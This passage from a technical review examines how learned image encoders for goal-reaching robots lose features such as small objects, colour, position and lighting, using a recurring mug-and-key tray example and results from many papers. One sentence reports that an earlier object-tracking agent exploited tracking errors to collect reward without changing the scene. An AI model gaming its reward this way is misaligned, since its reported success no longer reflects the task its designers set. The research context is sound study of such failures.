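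Contrastive training risked losing a different feature, the pattern on the floor. On three locomotion tasks, the new agent scored lower than Dreamer, for example 469 against 955 at making a simulated walker walk. The camera follows the robot in these tasks, so the agent has to judge the robot's speed from the floor moving past. But the robot's posture alone was enough to tell one moment from another, so the encoder could ignore the floor, and in one of the three tasks its checkered pattern disappeared from the embedding.

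### Encoding each object separately

Reconstruction would be expected to favour a large robot arm over a puck, because the arm covers far more pixels. One response is to cut out the objects before encoding them, as *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) does. *ROLL* started from Skew-Fit, a successor to RIG that also used one embedding for the whole scene. When the goal image showed the arm and puck in different places, the Skew-Fit robot often lined up its arm and ignored the puck.

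ROLL uses 2,000 images of the robot moving around an empty scene to learn what the background and the robot look like. It treats anything else that later appears as an object. A second autoencoder encodes only the cut-out objects, and its embedding supplies the reward, while the policy still receives the embedding of the whole scene. ROLL clearly beat Skew-Fit on four of five simulated tasks and matched it on the fifth, opening a door. Its embedding distance also followed the object's true distance from the goal much more closely.

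Cutting out objects brings its own invariances. The reward can't depend on the arm, so ROLL would be the wrong choice for Hara and Suzuki's stacking task, where success depends on the hand's final position. ROLL also assumes a static background, so a lamp that someone has switched on could appear as a new object. When the arm hides the puck, the cut-out image is almost empty, so ROLL adds a network with a memory of earlier frames, trained to give a partly hidden object the same embedding as a visible one. In a test that deleted 85% of the object's pixels in one frame, the average error in its estimated position was about 1 cm with this addition and 3.1 cm without it.

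Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, gave each object its own embedding, with one part for appearance and another for position. Their agent finds the object that looks most like the goal object, and its reward is minus the distance between the two positions. If nothing looks similar enough, the agent gets a fixed penalty. A tray without a key would therefore get the penalty instead of looking nearly finished.

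The method did significantly better than RIG and Skew-Fit at rearranging pucks and about as well as the better of the two at a simpler pushing task. It still did significantly worse than an agent that received the true coordinates. An earlier version followed objects from frame to frame instead of matching their appearance, and the agent learned to exploit tracking errors to collect reward without changing anything in the scene.

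This reward depends on position alone once the appearance is close enough, so a mug that got dirty while being moved could count as finished. The method also depends on detecting every object in the goal image. If the detector misses the key there, the agent has no goal for the key and will stop once it has placed the mug.

### Matching two views of the same image

Contrastive learning needs no decoder. Training software makes two altered copies, or views, of each image by cropping, flipping, recolouring or blurring it. The encoder turns every view into an embedding, and training makes the two embeddings from one image similar compared with embeddings from other images. In a batch of images, write uᵢ and vᵢ for the embeddings of the two views of image i. A common loss for that image is

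−log [ exp(uᵢ · vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ · vⱼ) ]

where the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching numbers, so it is large when two embeddings point the same way. The loss is small when uᵢ is much more similar to vᵢ than to the second view of any other image.

A batch of four trays, one for each combination of side and shade, shows how this removes a feature. One encoder records both features as (±1, ±1). Another records only the side, as ±√2, so that all the embeddings have the same length. One training scheme keeps the mug's shade in every view, and the other resets it at random in each view.

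| | Loss if the encoder records side and shade | Loss if it records only the side |
|---|---|---|
| Views keep the shade | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Views randomise the shade | 1.10 | 0.71 |

With the original shades, an encoder that records shade has a lower loss because shade separates the two trays that have the mug on the same side. With random shades, recording shade raises the loss because the two views of one tray often differ in shade, so training favours the encoder that ignores it.

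Cropping affects position in a similar way. The software cuts out a random part of the image and enlarges it to full size, so the mug might be at the left edge of one view and in the middle of the other, and the key might be missing from one of them. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (Zhang and Ma, 2022) describes how aligning two crops teaches misleading spatial information, and how aligning two recoloured views loses the fine colour differences that separate some flowers. Recolouring helps with most categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but harms the encoding of flowers, while rotation has the opposite effect.

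The size of the crop matters. Okada and Taniguchi used a mild crop, cutting 64×64 pixels from a 72×72 image, and without it the reaching score fell from 868 to 11. Two such crops can show the same object up to 8 pixels apart. An encoder that gives nearby positions identical embeddings loses position completely, as the previous section noted, but their robots still reached their targets. Presumably the positions did not merge because the encoder also had to tell different moments apart. For the tray by the front door, where the mug can be 4 pixels out of place, a designer would want shifts of at most 4 pixels.

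### What the two views do not share

In *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove a general result about this kind of loss. They use mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Given two views v₁ and v₂, a representation of v₁ is sufficient if it keeps all the information v₁ contains about v₂. It is minimal if it keeps the least information about v₁ of any sufficient representation. They argue that contrastive training tends towards a minimal sufficient representation because v₂ is the only supervision for encoding v₁.

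Their theorem says that, for any later task T,

I(v₁; T) = I(z; T) + I(v₁; T | v₂)

where z is the minimal sufficient representation. The left side is everything v₁ reveals about the task. The last term is the part that v₁ reveals and v₂ does not, and z loses all of it. Let v₁ be the whole tray, let T be whether the key is there, and let v₂ be a crop that always misses the key's corner. The key is worth one bit, v₂ reveals none of it, and so z retains nothing about the key.

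For tasks that estimate a quantity such as position, Wang and colleagues show that losing information raises the lowest achievable squared error exponentially, under some assumptions about the shape of the error distribution. Each lost bit multiplies that minimum by four, which doubles the typical error in centimetres. They suggest adding a second objective that increases the information z keeps about the image, for example by reconstructing the image from z. This objective doesn't depend on the task either, and if it uses squared pixel error, it will give too little weight to small objects for the reasons given above.

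The theorem assumes that z contains only what the two views share. This holds when v₂ never shows the key, but it can fail when v₂ sometimes does. Suppose one crop in ten includes the key, so that on average the views share a tenth of a bit about it. Because the second crop is random and might show the key, an encoder can keep that information only by recording the key in every image. The smallest sufficient representation therefore contains the whole bit. The training objective rewards recording the key only weakly, however, so training may give it little weight in the embedding.

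Wang and colleagues credit Tian and colleagues (2020) with finding that the best views for one task may be wrong for another. Ericsson and Gouk tested this on real images in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2021). They trained three copies of the same network on ImageNet, using only crops and flips for the first, only changes of colour and blur for the second, and the usual mixture of everything for the third. They then measured how similar an image's embedding stayed when they altered the image (1 means its direction did not change), and how well a simple model could do various tasks from the frozen embeddings.

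| Test | Crops and flips | Colour and blur | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity after changing the hue | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Similarity after rotating the image | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Identifying flowers (accuracy) | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Locating points on faces (R²) | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

R² is the share of the variation that the simple model explains. A network with random weights scored 0.21 on the flowers and 0.24 on the faces. Each specialised encoder therefore did no better than an untrained network on the task that needed the feature its training had varied. The usual mixture did best on flowers, but on faces it was well behind the encoder trained without crops. Joining the embeddings of all three encoders gave 0.81 on flowers and 0.65 on faces. A model trained on the joint embedding can learn which features to use, but a plain distance would include the nuisances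 each part retains.

Probes recovered more information from the embeddings than these scores suggest. On computer-generated scenes, a flexible probe recovered an object's colour from the colour-and-blur encoder with an R² of 0.56, compared with 0.93 for the crop-and-flip encoder. So the colour-and-blur encoder kept some colour information, although changing an image's hue hardly moved its embedding. This matches the middle row of the table of lost keys in the first section, where a probe can find the key but the distance hardly responds to it. Cropping removed less position information than is often assumed. Probes recovered an object's position with an R² of 0.84 to 0.91 from the crop-and-flip encoder, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 from the colour-and-blur encoder. The gap was wider for rotation.

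An alteration's name also doesn't reliably indicate which invariance it teaches. Ericsson and Gouk tested encoders on photographs in which a spotlight moved around an object. The encoder trained on crops and flips was more invariant to this lighting change than the one trained on changes of colour and brightness, perhaps because the spotlight hid different parts of the object, much as a crop does.

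### Features that vanish without being altered

In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) argue that views don't work by teaching invariance alone. They point out that a useful encoder can't be fully invariant to brightness shifts, because enough repeated shifts turn every image black or white. Researchers could make an encoder ignore colour by converting every image to grey, but they don't, because many tasks need colour. Tamkin and colleagues propose that occasionally altering a feature stops it from becoming a shortcut, an easy way to match views that leaves little pressure to learn other features.

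To test this, they overlaid digits, letters or shapes on small photographs and trained encoders on the results. Some encoders were trained with the standard alterations, and others with a viewmaker, a network trained to make the matching as hard as possible, which often obscured the overlay. With digits overlaid, the standard encoder identified the object in the photograph 58.8% of the time, down from 86.2% on photographs without digits, and read the digit 86.7% of the time. The viewmaker's encoder reached 69.3% on the objects and 94.3% on the digits, even though its training had often made the digits unreadable. With shapes overlaid, the viewmaker's encoder was also better on the photographs. With letters, it was better on the letters but slightly worse on the photographs.

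These results agree with the example of the crop that shows the key one time in ten, in that an encoder can still learn a feature that survives in some of the views. They also show a risk that a list of alterations doesn't reveal, because encoders learned less about the object in the photograph when an easier feature was available. An encoder trained on photographs of trays in different kitchens could match views by the kitchen and learn little about the keys, even if no view altered a key.

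The layer that supplies the embedding also matters. Most contrastive methods add a small network, the projection head, after the encoder during training and discard it afterwards. Zhang and Ma repeat a common conjecture that this head removes features such as colour so that the encoder doesn't have to. If so, a goal embedding taken from before the head should keep more of these features than one taken from after it, though comparing both would be wise.

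### Matching images to captions

CLIP and similar models learn from captioned images. Their loss is much like the contrastive one, with the caption as the second view, so Wang and colleagues' theorem applies to it as well. The two views don't share details that people leave out of their captions. Someone describing the tray might write "a mug and a key on a tray", but few people would add that the mug is near the left edge, and fewer still would say how near. Even a detail in the caption matters little if the rest of the caption is enough to pick the image out of the batch. By this argument, the encoder may lose exact positions, counts, small objects and slight differences of colour.

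The evidence on colour is weak. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 encoders on plain patches of colour. For each of 18 reference colours, it used 500 nearby colours, half of which people can't easily tell from the reference. It compared that half with the 250 colours whose embeddings were most similar to the reference's. The score was the number of colours in both sets divided by the number in either. Caption-trained models came at both ends of the ranking. AIM-v2 scored best, at about 0.22, while several others were among the worst. The paper describes the responses of OpenCLIP models as smooth, spread out and little affected by subtle differences of colour.

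A score of 0.22 is hard to interpret, though, because picking 250 of the 500 colours at random would give an overlap of about 125 and a score of 125/375, or 0.33. The method as described therefore puts even the best encoder below chance, which seems implausible for encoders whose responses partly follow the shape of the human regions. The ranking may still be meaningful, but the absolute scores can't show how poorly encoders distinguish colours. Ehab and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi in which, of 16 networks, only CLIP models closely matched people's judgements of how similar 93 colours were. A caption-trained encoder may thus arrange colours much as people do and still miss a slight difference in shade. Such differences would matter for matching paint, but they hardly matter for the tray, where the mugs are plainly dark or light.

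A larger robot test also had mixed results. In *HIVE-Bench*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of policy on top of 20 frozen encoders and measured success on 24 simulated two-handed tasks. On the 12 kitchen tasks, the original CLIP came last with 11.44% success. SigLIP2, a later caption-trained model of the same size, reached 29.11%, close to the 32.28% of DINOv2, which learned from images alone. MAE, which learns by rebuilding hidden parts of images, reached 25.28%. On the other 12 tasks, the three best encoders scored 51% to 54%, and all three came from large models that process both images and text. The encoder rankings on the two sets of tasks agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.43).

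Liang and colleagues conclude that the type of training is too broad a category to base the choice of encoder on. Published scores for recognising objects, estimating depth or matching points between images didn't reliably predict success either. The training signal is a good guide to which features to check first, but those features still have to be checked.

### One vector for the image or one for each patch

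Many recent encoders divide an image into square patches and output a vector for each. Averaging these vectors gives one short embedding of the whole image that is easy to store and compare, but it can lose position regardless of how the encoder was trained. For example, if the tray were divided into 256 patches of 4×4 pixels and each vector depended only on what its patch shows, moving the mug from pixel 8 to pixel 40 would rearrange the same 256 vectors and leave their average unchanged. In real encoders, a patch's vector also depends on its location and surroundings, so the average does change, but it is uncertain by how much.

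Averaging the patch vectors also dilutes the effect of small objects. Suppose the key overlaps four patches and shifts each of their vectors by the same vector of length 1, while a brighter lamp shifts all 256 by a vector of length a. The average vector moves by 4/256 = 1/64 when the key disappears and by a when the lamp changes, so a lamp shift of 1/64 matches the effect of the key. If the robot instead compares the images patch by patch and takes the mean squared difference, the key contributes 4/256 and the lamp a². The lamp must then shift each patch by 1/8 to match the key, which is eight times as much.

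In HIVE-Bench, replacing the patches of each camera view with their average and retraining the policy cut success on the kitchen tasks from 32.28% to 9.94% for DINOv2 and from 31.22% to 6.44% for its successor, DINOv3. Success fell in 23 of the 24 combinations of encoder and task. This shows that averaging removes information that robots need, but not that a distance between patches makes a good success test, because the patches here were inputs to a policy, which can learn which ones to attend to.

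A plain patch-by-patch distance would still make mistakes on the tray. Sliding the mug 4 pixels, which the person accepts, uncovers four patches and covers four others. If every changed patch counts equally, the slide counts as eight, while a missing key counts as at most four. The robot would therefore rank a tray without the key above a finished tray with the mug slightly out of place.

### Matching the signal to the list

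For the tray by the front door, the person accepts either shade of mug and any lighting, requires the key, and allows the mug to be up to 4 pixels out of place in either direction. Contrastive training with strong brightness changes fits these requirements because it makes the encoder ignore the mug's shade and the lighting. Large random crops are unsuitable because they can remove the key and move the mug. If the person wanted the dark mug, the brightness changes would be a mistake too. Either way, the training images should include many trays with and without the key, and the designer should keep the patches separate.

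The table lists what to check first for each type of training and for averaging patches. The results from 2022 and earlier come from older and mostly smaller networks, so they are better evidence of how a feature gets lost than of how much a current encoder loses.

| Training signal or design choice | Features most at risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the whole image | Small, thin or faint objects, and anything that seldom varies in the training images | Pixel arithmetic on the tray. Okada and Taniguchi found small objects missing from Dreamer's rebuilt images, or in the wrong place |
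| Encoding objects separately | The arm, the background, and objects the detector misses | Follows from the design of ROLL and of the method by Zadaianchuk and colleagues. Neither tested it directly |
| Matching recoloured views | Colour and shade | Ericsson and Gouk: 0.20 on flowers, compared with 0.74 for crops and flips |
| Matching cropped views | Exact position, rotation, and objects near the edge | Ericsson and Gouk: 0.17 on points on faces, compared with 0.68 for colour and blur |
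| Matching views of any kind | Features that an easier feature makes unnecessary | Tamkin and colleagues: overlaid digits cut object recognition from 86.2% to 58.8% |
| Matching captions | Details that people seldom write down, such as exact position and slight colour differences | Mostly argument. Results from Ehab and colleagues and Liang and colleagues vary widely between caption-trained models |
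| Averaging patches into one vector | Position and small objects | Liang and colleagues: robot success fell from 32.28% to 9.94% and from 31.22% to 6.44% |

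## Choosing an encoder trained on behaviour

As a robot acts, it can record the view before each action, the action, the view after it and sometimes a reward. An encoder trained on this record can keep a feature because of its consequences, even if the feature is as small as the key on the tray, which covers only nine pixels. But the embedding may lose a feature that had no consequences in the record, even if the person cares about it.

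An encoder trained on behaviour can learn to preserve the rewards that follow from a state, the time needed to reach a goal, or the best next action. Even if it preserves one of these exactly, it can still merge two scenes that differ in another.

### Merging states with the same rewards ahead

Two states are bisimilar if they meet the φ_model condition from the table of state abstractions, which compares rewards and next states under every action. A bisimulation metric turns this condition into a distance, so that nearly equivalent states lie close together. A common form is

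d(s, s′) = |r − r′| + γ W(P, P′)

Here r and r′ are the rewards in the two states, P and P′ are the probability distributions over the next state, and γ is the discount factor. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P into P′. The formula uses d itself to measure that distance, so the definition is recursive. When each state has only one possible next state, W equals the distance d between the two next states.

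This version uses the rewards and next states that follow from the agent's current policy. An older version compares two states under whichever action makes them differ most, so it doesn't depend on the policy, but it is hard to compute from images.

Suppose the tray robot gets a reward of 1 at every step when the mug is on the left and the key is on the tray, and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The mug is already in place, and the robot's policy is to fetch the key. F is the finished tray, K₁ is one step from finished, and K₂ is two steps from finished.

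d(F, K₁) = 1 + 0.9 × d(F, F) = 1

d(F, K₂) = 1 + 0.9 × d(F, K₁) = 1.9

d(K₁, K₂) = 0 + 0.9 × d(F, K₁) = 0.9

The distance from F keeps growing with the number of steps, towards a limit of 10. Two finished trays, one in dim light and one in bright light, have equal rewards now and at the next step if their lamps don't change. Their distance D therefore satisfies D = 0.9D, so D = 0. The missing key produces a distance of at least 1 even though it changes only nine pixels, while the lamp changes all 4,096 and has no effect on the distance.

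Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) built an encoder on this idea in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* and called the method Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). Training takes pairs of views from the agent's past experience and adjusts the encoder so that the distance between their embeddings (the sum of absolute differences) matches the right-hand side of the equation. A second network predicts the next embedding to give P and P′. The policy improves at the same time, so the target distances keep changing.

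DBC was tested on simulated robots with tasks such as walking, running and spinning an object. With a plain background, a method that learns by rebuilding images generally did best. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot, every method except DBC began to do worse. With ordinary videos playing in the background, DBC did substantially better than the rest. In a simulated highway drive, it covered 179 m on average, compared with 123 m for an agent that had no separate training signal for its encoder and 107 m for DeepMDP, an earlier method related to bisimulation. However, DeepMDP's crashes were less severe, and each method was trained only three times.

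After the highway training, the encoder gave similar representations to views with an obstacle on the right, whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. This suits an agent that only has to avoid collisions. If someone gave the agent a goal image of its car parked behind the bright car, the same invariance could make it stop behind the truck instead.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an encoder with exact bisimulation distances keeps every feature that influences the reward, directly or through later states. It can therefore be reused for a new task whose reward depends on some of the same features. In their tests, an encoder trained for walking also worked for standing and running without further training. They warn that it would not work for picking up objects, because objects are unlikely to affect a reward for walking, so the encoder will ignore them.

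Bisimulation is limited as a way to learn a goal representation, because the encoder separates trays with and without the key only if the training reward already depended on the key. Computing that reward requires checking for the key throughout training, and outside a simulator, the goal representation was supposed to provide that check.

### When every reward is zero

Many goal-reaching tasks give a reward only at the goal, and a robot early in training may never reach it. Then r = r′ for every pair of states it has visited, and the equation becomes d = γW(P, P′). Setting every distance to 0 solves this equation whatever the transition probabilities are, and it is the only bounded solution. If D is the largest distance between any two states, W can't exceed D, so D is at most γD. Since γ < 1, D must be 0.

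An encoder that fits this solution gives every view, including the goal image, the same embedding, so with any success threshold the robot would report success before moving. A policy that uses the embedding receives the same input in every state, so it is unlikely to reach its first reward, which would have separated the states' embeddings again.

The shrinkage is gradual. In *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) prove that in a deterministic world, once the agent's behaviour has settled into a steady pattern, the average distance between two random states is the average difference in their rewards divided by 1 − γ. If the tray robot spends half its time with a finished tray, two random moments differ in reward half the time, and the average distance is 0.5/0.1 = 5. If it spends 1% of its time with one, they differ 1.98% of the time, and the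 average distance is about 0.2.

Distances between embeddings can also grow without limit. The agent computes W from predicted embeddings, and if the predictions always lie further apart than the embeddings they came from, each update raises the target for the next one. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent this by capping the length of every embedding. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the cap is 5, so no two embeddings can be more than 10 apart, the same limit as in the tray example.

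One method for countering collapse gives the agent an extra reward for reaching states that its model predicted badly, so that rewards vary before the first success. It also trains a small network to infer the agent's action from the embeddings immediately before and after it. This task, called inverse dynamics, would be impossible if all the embeddings were the same.

They tested these changes on simple control tasks. In one, the agent balances a pole, and they shrank the range of angles that earns a reward to 1% of its usual size. DBC failed even without distractions. A standard method that doesn't use bisimulation solved the task without distractions but failed when they added many random numbers to its input. DBC with the cap and the extra rewards solved both versions. In another, a car must climb a hill and is rewarded very rarely. Every method without the extra rewards scored close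 to zero, and DBC with the extra rewards succeeded only when it also had the cap.

These remedies protect the policy's input, but they don't guarantee that the embedding keeps what a person cares about. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong expect the extra reward to shrink as the predictions improve, and the embeddings of states that only this reward kept apart may then become similar. Training with inverse dynamics keeps the information needed to identify the agent's own actions, so the embedding tends to lose features the agent can't influence. They regard this as an advantage, and it is for a cloud or a flickering screen. But a light on the wall might show when the person wants the tray. The robot never switches the light, so the network can identify every action without it, even though the right action depends on it. They also warn that removing information that seems unrelated to the task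 could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) change the reward term. They train a network to predict each state's reward as a bell curve with a minimum width, and replace |r − r′| with the absolute difference between random draws from two such curves. The draws almost always differ, so distances stay above zero even where every true reward is zero. If the curves have the same centre and standard deviation σ, the average difference is 2σ/√π, about 1.13σ, and with γ = 0.9 the distances can reach ten times that. They report that their full method, which also rewards the agent for exploring, outperformed recent alternatives on simulated robot-arm and maze tasks.

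The theorem guarantees that distances are above zero, but not that they are informative. If the curves have the same centre and width everywhere, every pair of unfinished trays is equally far apart, whether they differ in the key or in the lamp. Useful differences have to come from the predictions. The network learns to predict the discounted sum of rewards over several steps, so after the robot's first success it can predict a higher total for the states that led to that success than for others.

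### Describing a goal by how long it takes to reach

An encoder can also learn from time, without a reward designed for each task. In a deterministic world, the temporal distance from a state to a goal is the smallest number of steps needed to get there. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) defines it more generally through value. If the agent gets a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by γ for each step, the best achievable value is V* = γᵈ, where d is the temporal distance. So d = log_γ V*, and this formula still works when chance affects the outcome.

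A dual goal representation describes a goal by its temporal distances from all states. Suppose that sliding the mug across the tray takes one step, and adding or removing the key takes two.

| Goal | From left, key | From left, no key | From right, key | From right, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug left, key | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mug left, no key | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Mug right, key | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

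The Euclidean distance between the first two rows is 4, and between the first and third it is 2. The key therefore counts twice as much as the mug's side, because it takes twice as long to fix. In the images, the mug's side counted more than five times as much as the key. However, a fault that is quick to fix adds little distance, even if the person would reject the tray because of it.

Park and colleagues prove that some policy that sees only the current state and the goal's list performs as well as the best policy that sees the goal itself. For each action, this policy looks up the distances of the possible next states in the list. It then picks the action with the highest expected γᵈ, which is also the action with the highest Q-value.

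With camera images or a continuous space, the full list would be infinitely long, so the practical method approximates it. It trains a value estimate of the form ψ(s)·φ(g), the dot product of two embeddings, and keeps φ(g) as the goal's embedding. A separate policy then learns to act with φ(g) as input.

The dual embedding was tested on 20 tasks from OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recordings. In 13 of these tasks, the agent saw true coordinates. For those 13, the table gives the average success rates of three learning algorithms with the dual embedding, the unencoded goal, and the best of four earlier learned representations.

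| Learning algorithm | Unencoded goal | Best earlier representation | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL (learns values, then a policy) | 34% | 35% | 41% |
| CRL (contrastive) | 33% | 30% | 39% |
| GCFBC (imitates the recordings) | 20% | 23% | 23% |

The gains are moderate and vary by task. With GCIVL, the dual embedding raised the success rate on a two-cube task from 35% to 60%, but lowered it on a ball-dribbling task from 47% to 31%.

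The dual embedding was best or tied for best on five of the seven tasks with camera images. On the other two, puzzles in which pressing a button also changes the colours of its neighbours, every learned representation scored 0%, while a policy that received the goal image reached 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues think their method failed because it encodes the goal separately from the current view. The successful policies stacked the two images before processing them, and when the researchers processed the images separately without a learned goal representation, success also fell to 0%. The formula from the first section also encodes the goal image separately, so it may have the same problem.

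### A lamp the robot cannot switch

Park and colleagues also prove that dual representations ignore noise. They assume that every observation comes from exactly one hidden state. For an image, the hidden state could be the true positions of the robot and the objects, and many images can show the same hidden state. The agent reaches the goal when its hidden state equals the goal's. Because the reward depends only on hidden states, two goal images of the same hidden state have the same value, and hence the same temporal distance, from every starting point. The two images therefore have the same representation.

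The theorem therefore relies on whoever defines the hidden state to decide what counts as noise, by choosing what to leave out. Suppose the goal image shows the finished tray under a bright lamp, but the room is now dim and the robot can't control the lamp. The result depends on whether the hidden state includes the lamp.

| The lamp in the model | Representations of the bright goal and the dim goal | Behaviour when the room is dim and the goal image is bright |
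|---|---|---|
| Affects only the image | Identical | The robot finishes the tray and counts it as done |
| Belongs to the state and never changes | Completely different, because each goal is unreachable from half the states | No action brings the goal nearer, so the robot has no reason even to move the mug |
| Belongs to the state and changes by chance | Different only in the entries for finished trays | The robot finishes the tray and waits for the lamp |

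In the last row, suppose the lamp is on or off with equal probability at each step. With γ = 0.9, a finished tray in the wrong light has a value of 0.45/(1 − 0.45) = 0.82, or a temporal distance of 1.9 steps. A tray that is n steps from finished is n + 0.9 steps from the goal whether the goal image is bright or dim, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off when the robot finishes. The lists for the bright and dim goals therefore differ in only two entries, however many states there are, whereas removing the key from the goal changes every entry. The exact representation records the lamp, but a list built from a sample of states, or a short learned embedding, could easily lose it.

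If the person doesn't care about the light, the first row is correct and the second makes the robot useless. If they want the tray under a bright lamp because they can't see well, the first row produces a false success. No training signal based on the robot's own abilities can distinguish these cases, because the robot can't control the lamp in either one. The designer has to decide whether to include the lamp in the list of features.

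The practical method may not follow the first row even when the designer intends it to. During training, a recorded state counts as the goal only if the two are identical, and the algorithm has no access to hidden states. If the lamp never changes within a recording, no recorded route leads from a dim view to a bright goal, so the encoder may learn to place the two far apart. Park and colleagues found that policies using the dual embedding coped better when they added random noise to the goals in three environments. But nobody would want a goal representation to keep that noise, so the test gives little evidence about how the encoder treats a change in the lamp.

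### Knowing how far without knowing which way

Some robots divide a long task between a planner, which picks a series of nearby subgoals, and a controller, which moves towards each one. The planner passes each subgoal to the controller as an embedding, often learned by training a network to predict values. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an embedding can be inadequate for the controller even if it predicts every value perfectly.

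Their example is a number line on which the agent can step one place left or right, and each step before it reaches the goal costs 1. The best achievable value is

V*(s, g) = −(1 − γ^|s − g|) / (1 − γ)

The value depends only on |s − g|, the distance between the agent's position s and the goal g, so an embedding that consists of this one number predicts the value exactly. If the agent is at 5, goals 4 and 6 have the same embedding, 1, and the same value, −1, but the agent has to step left for goal 4 and right for goal 6. A controller that receives only the agent's position and this embedding must act the same way for both, so if the goals are equally likely, it will be wrong half the time. The embedding s − g also predicts the value exactly, and it distinguishes the goals because it is 1 for goal 4 and −1 for goal 6.

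Dual representations avoid this problem because they list the goal's distance from every state. An agent at 5 can compare the entries for 4 and 6 and step to whichever is closer to the goal. The problem occurs when an encoder takes the current state and the goal together and keeps only the distance between them. The planner-and-controller system that Hyeon and colleagues study computes its embedding from both the state and the goal, so its value training doesn't rule out the problem.

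They call an embedding value-sufficient if, together with the current state, it determines the value, and action-sufficient if it keeps all the information in the goal about the best action. Write S for the current state, G for the goal, A for the best action, Z for the embedding and π for the controller. The controller's average error, or risk, is

E[KL(P(A|S,G) ‖ π(A|S,Z))] = E[KL(P(A|S,Z) ‖ π(A|S,Z))] + I(A; G | S, Z)

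KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts another, and E is an average over states and goals. The first term on the right is the gap between this controller and the best controller that sees only S and Z, and training can reduce it. The last term is the information about the best action that is in the goal but missing from the embedding, and training cannot remove it. On the number line, with left and right equally likely, the last term is one bit for |s − g| and zero for s − g.

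Hyeon and colleagues tested the theory exactly in a 4×4 grid world with a gripper and two cubes, small enough to compute every best action. Across the many goal embeddings they compared, success was much more closely related to the loss of action information than to the loss of value information. An embedding that kept only the directions to the goal tended to succeed even though it couldn't predict values, while one that kept only the exact value did badly.

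Their remedy is to train the encoder and controller together to predict the recorded actions. They prove that, if the recorded actions are optimal, the lost action information is at most the gap between the training loss and its lowest possible value. The table shows success rates on OGBench for the same system with two embeddings.

| Task | Embedding trained on values | Embedding trained on actions |
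|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Everyday objects | 56% | 78% |
| Cubes, from camera images | 5% | 53% |
| Everyday objects, from camera images | 23% | 53% |

The camera results come from only three training runs each, and the gains were smaller with noisier recordings (from 25% to 29% for two cubes). A simpler method without a planner reached 69% on the two-cube task, so the new embedding doesn't make this system the best choice everywhere. Giving the controller the unencoded subgoal, which loses no information, resulted in only 27% on two cubes and 23% on three, apparently because so much irrelevant detail was hard for the planner to predict.

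Training on actions can also make an encoder lose a feature that training on values would preserve. Because the lamp changes by chance, the best plan is to finish the tray and then wait, whether the goal image is bright or dim. The best action never depends on the lamp in the goal image, so an embedding without the lamp is action-sufficient. It isn't value-sufficient, because a finished tray in the wrong light is still 1.9 steps from the goal and the embedding doesn't capture that distance. A robot that judged success by this embedding would accept the wrong light. The key can disappear in the same way if the recordings only show the robot moving mugs, because no recorded action then depends on whether the goal image includes a key.

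### How much a policy uses the goal embedding

Better goal embeddings don't always lead to better control. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the learned dual embedding with an exact one in simulated mazes (*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026). The agent was a point, a four-legged robot or a humanoid, and it saw true coordinates instead of images. They computed the shortest path to each goal from 64 or 256 landmark positions and kept the rest of the training the same. The exact embedding made no statistically detectable difference in six of nine comparisons, was better in two and was worse in one.

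They then added increasing amounts of noise to the exact distances in a large maze with the four-legged robot. Even when the embedding ranked distant goals roughly in reverse order, success fell by only 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 with CRL, and these drops were too small to distinguish from chance variation. Finally, they gave every maze cell a list of random numbers as its goal embedding.

| Goal embedding, four-legged robot in the large maze, GCIVL | Success |
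|---|---|
| Learned dual embedding | 32.2% |
| Exact shortest-path distances | 30.0% |
| Random numbers | 31.9% |

Adding the same kind of random code to the agent's description of its own position more than doubled success. Adding sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates instead, which requires no map, raised success from 32.2% to 83.9%. With those features in place, success was still 12.9 points higher with the learned dual embedding than with the unencoded goal.

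These results don't show that over-invariance is harmless. The random code changed how the embeddings were arranged but gave each cell its own numbers, so goals in different cells never shared an embedding. The study also covers only navigation with known coordinates. Sakib and colleagues found that the benefits of their position features did not extend to manipulation, and they did not test those features on images. Hyeon and colleagues found their largest gains in manipulation from images, where an encoder has more irrelevant detail to discard and more chances to discard something the task needs.

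The distance formula in the first section both detects the goal and provides a graded reward, but with the random code it would do only the first. Two independent lists of 256 random numbers, each with a variance of 1, are about √512 ≈ 22.6 apart, and a list is at distance 0 from itself. A threshold of 10 would therefore identify the goal cell almost perfectly. The same distance would be useless as a graded reward, because every wrong cell is about equally far from the goal.

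A robot can use one embedding to choose its actions and another to judge the result, since the two tasks need different information. For the tray by the front door, the policy's embedding could be trained on actions, using recordings in which the robot fetches keys as well as moving mugs. The embedding used to judge the result must represent the key even when the robot can't fetch it, and should leave out the lamp only because the person has said that any lighting will do.

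## Setting the distance and the threshold

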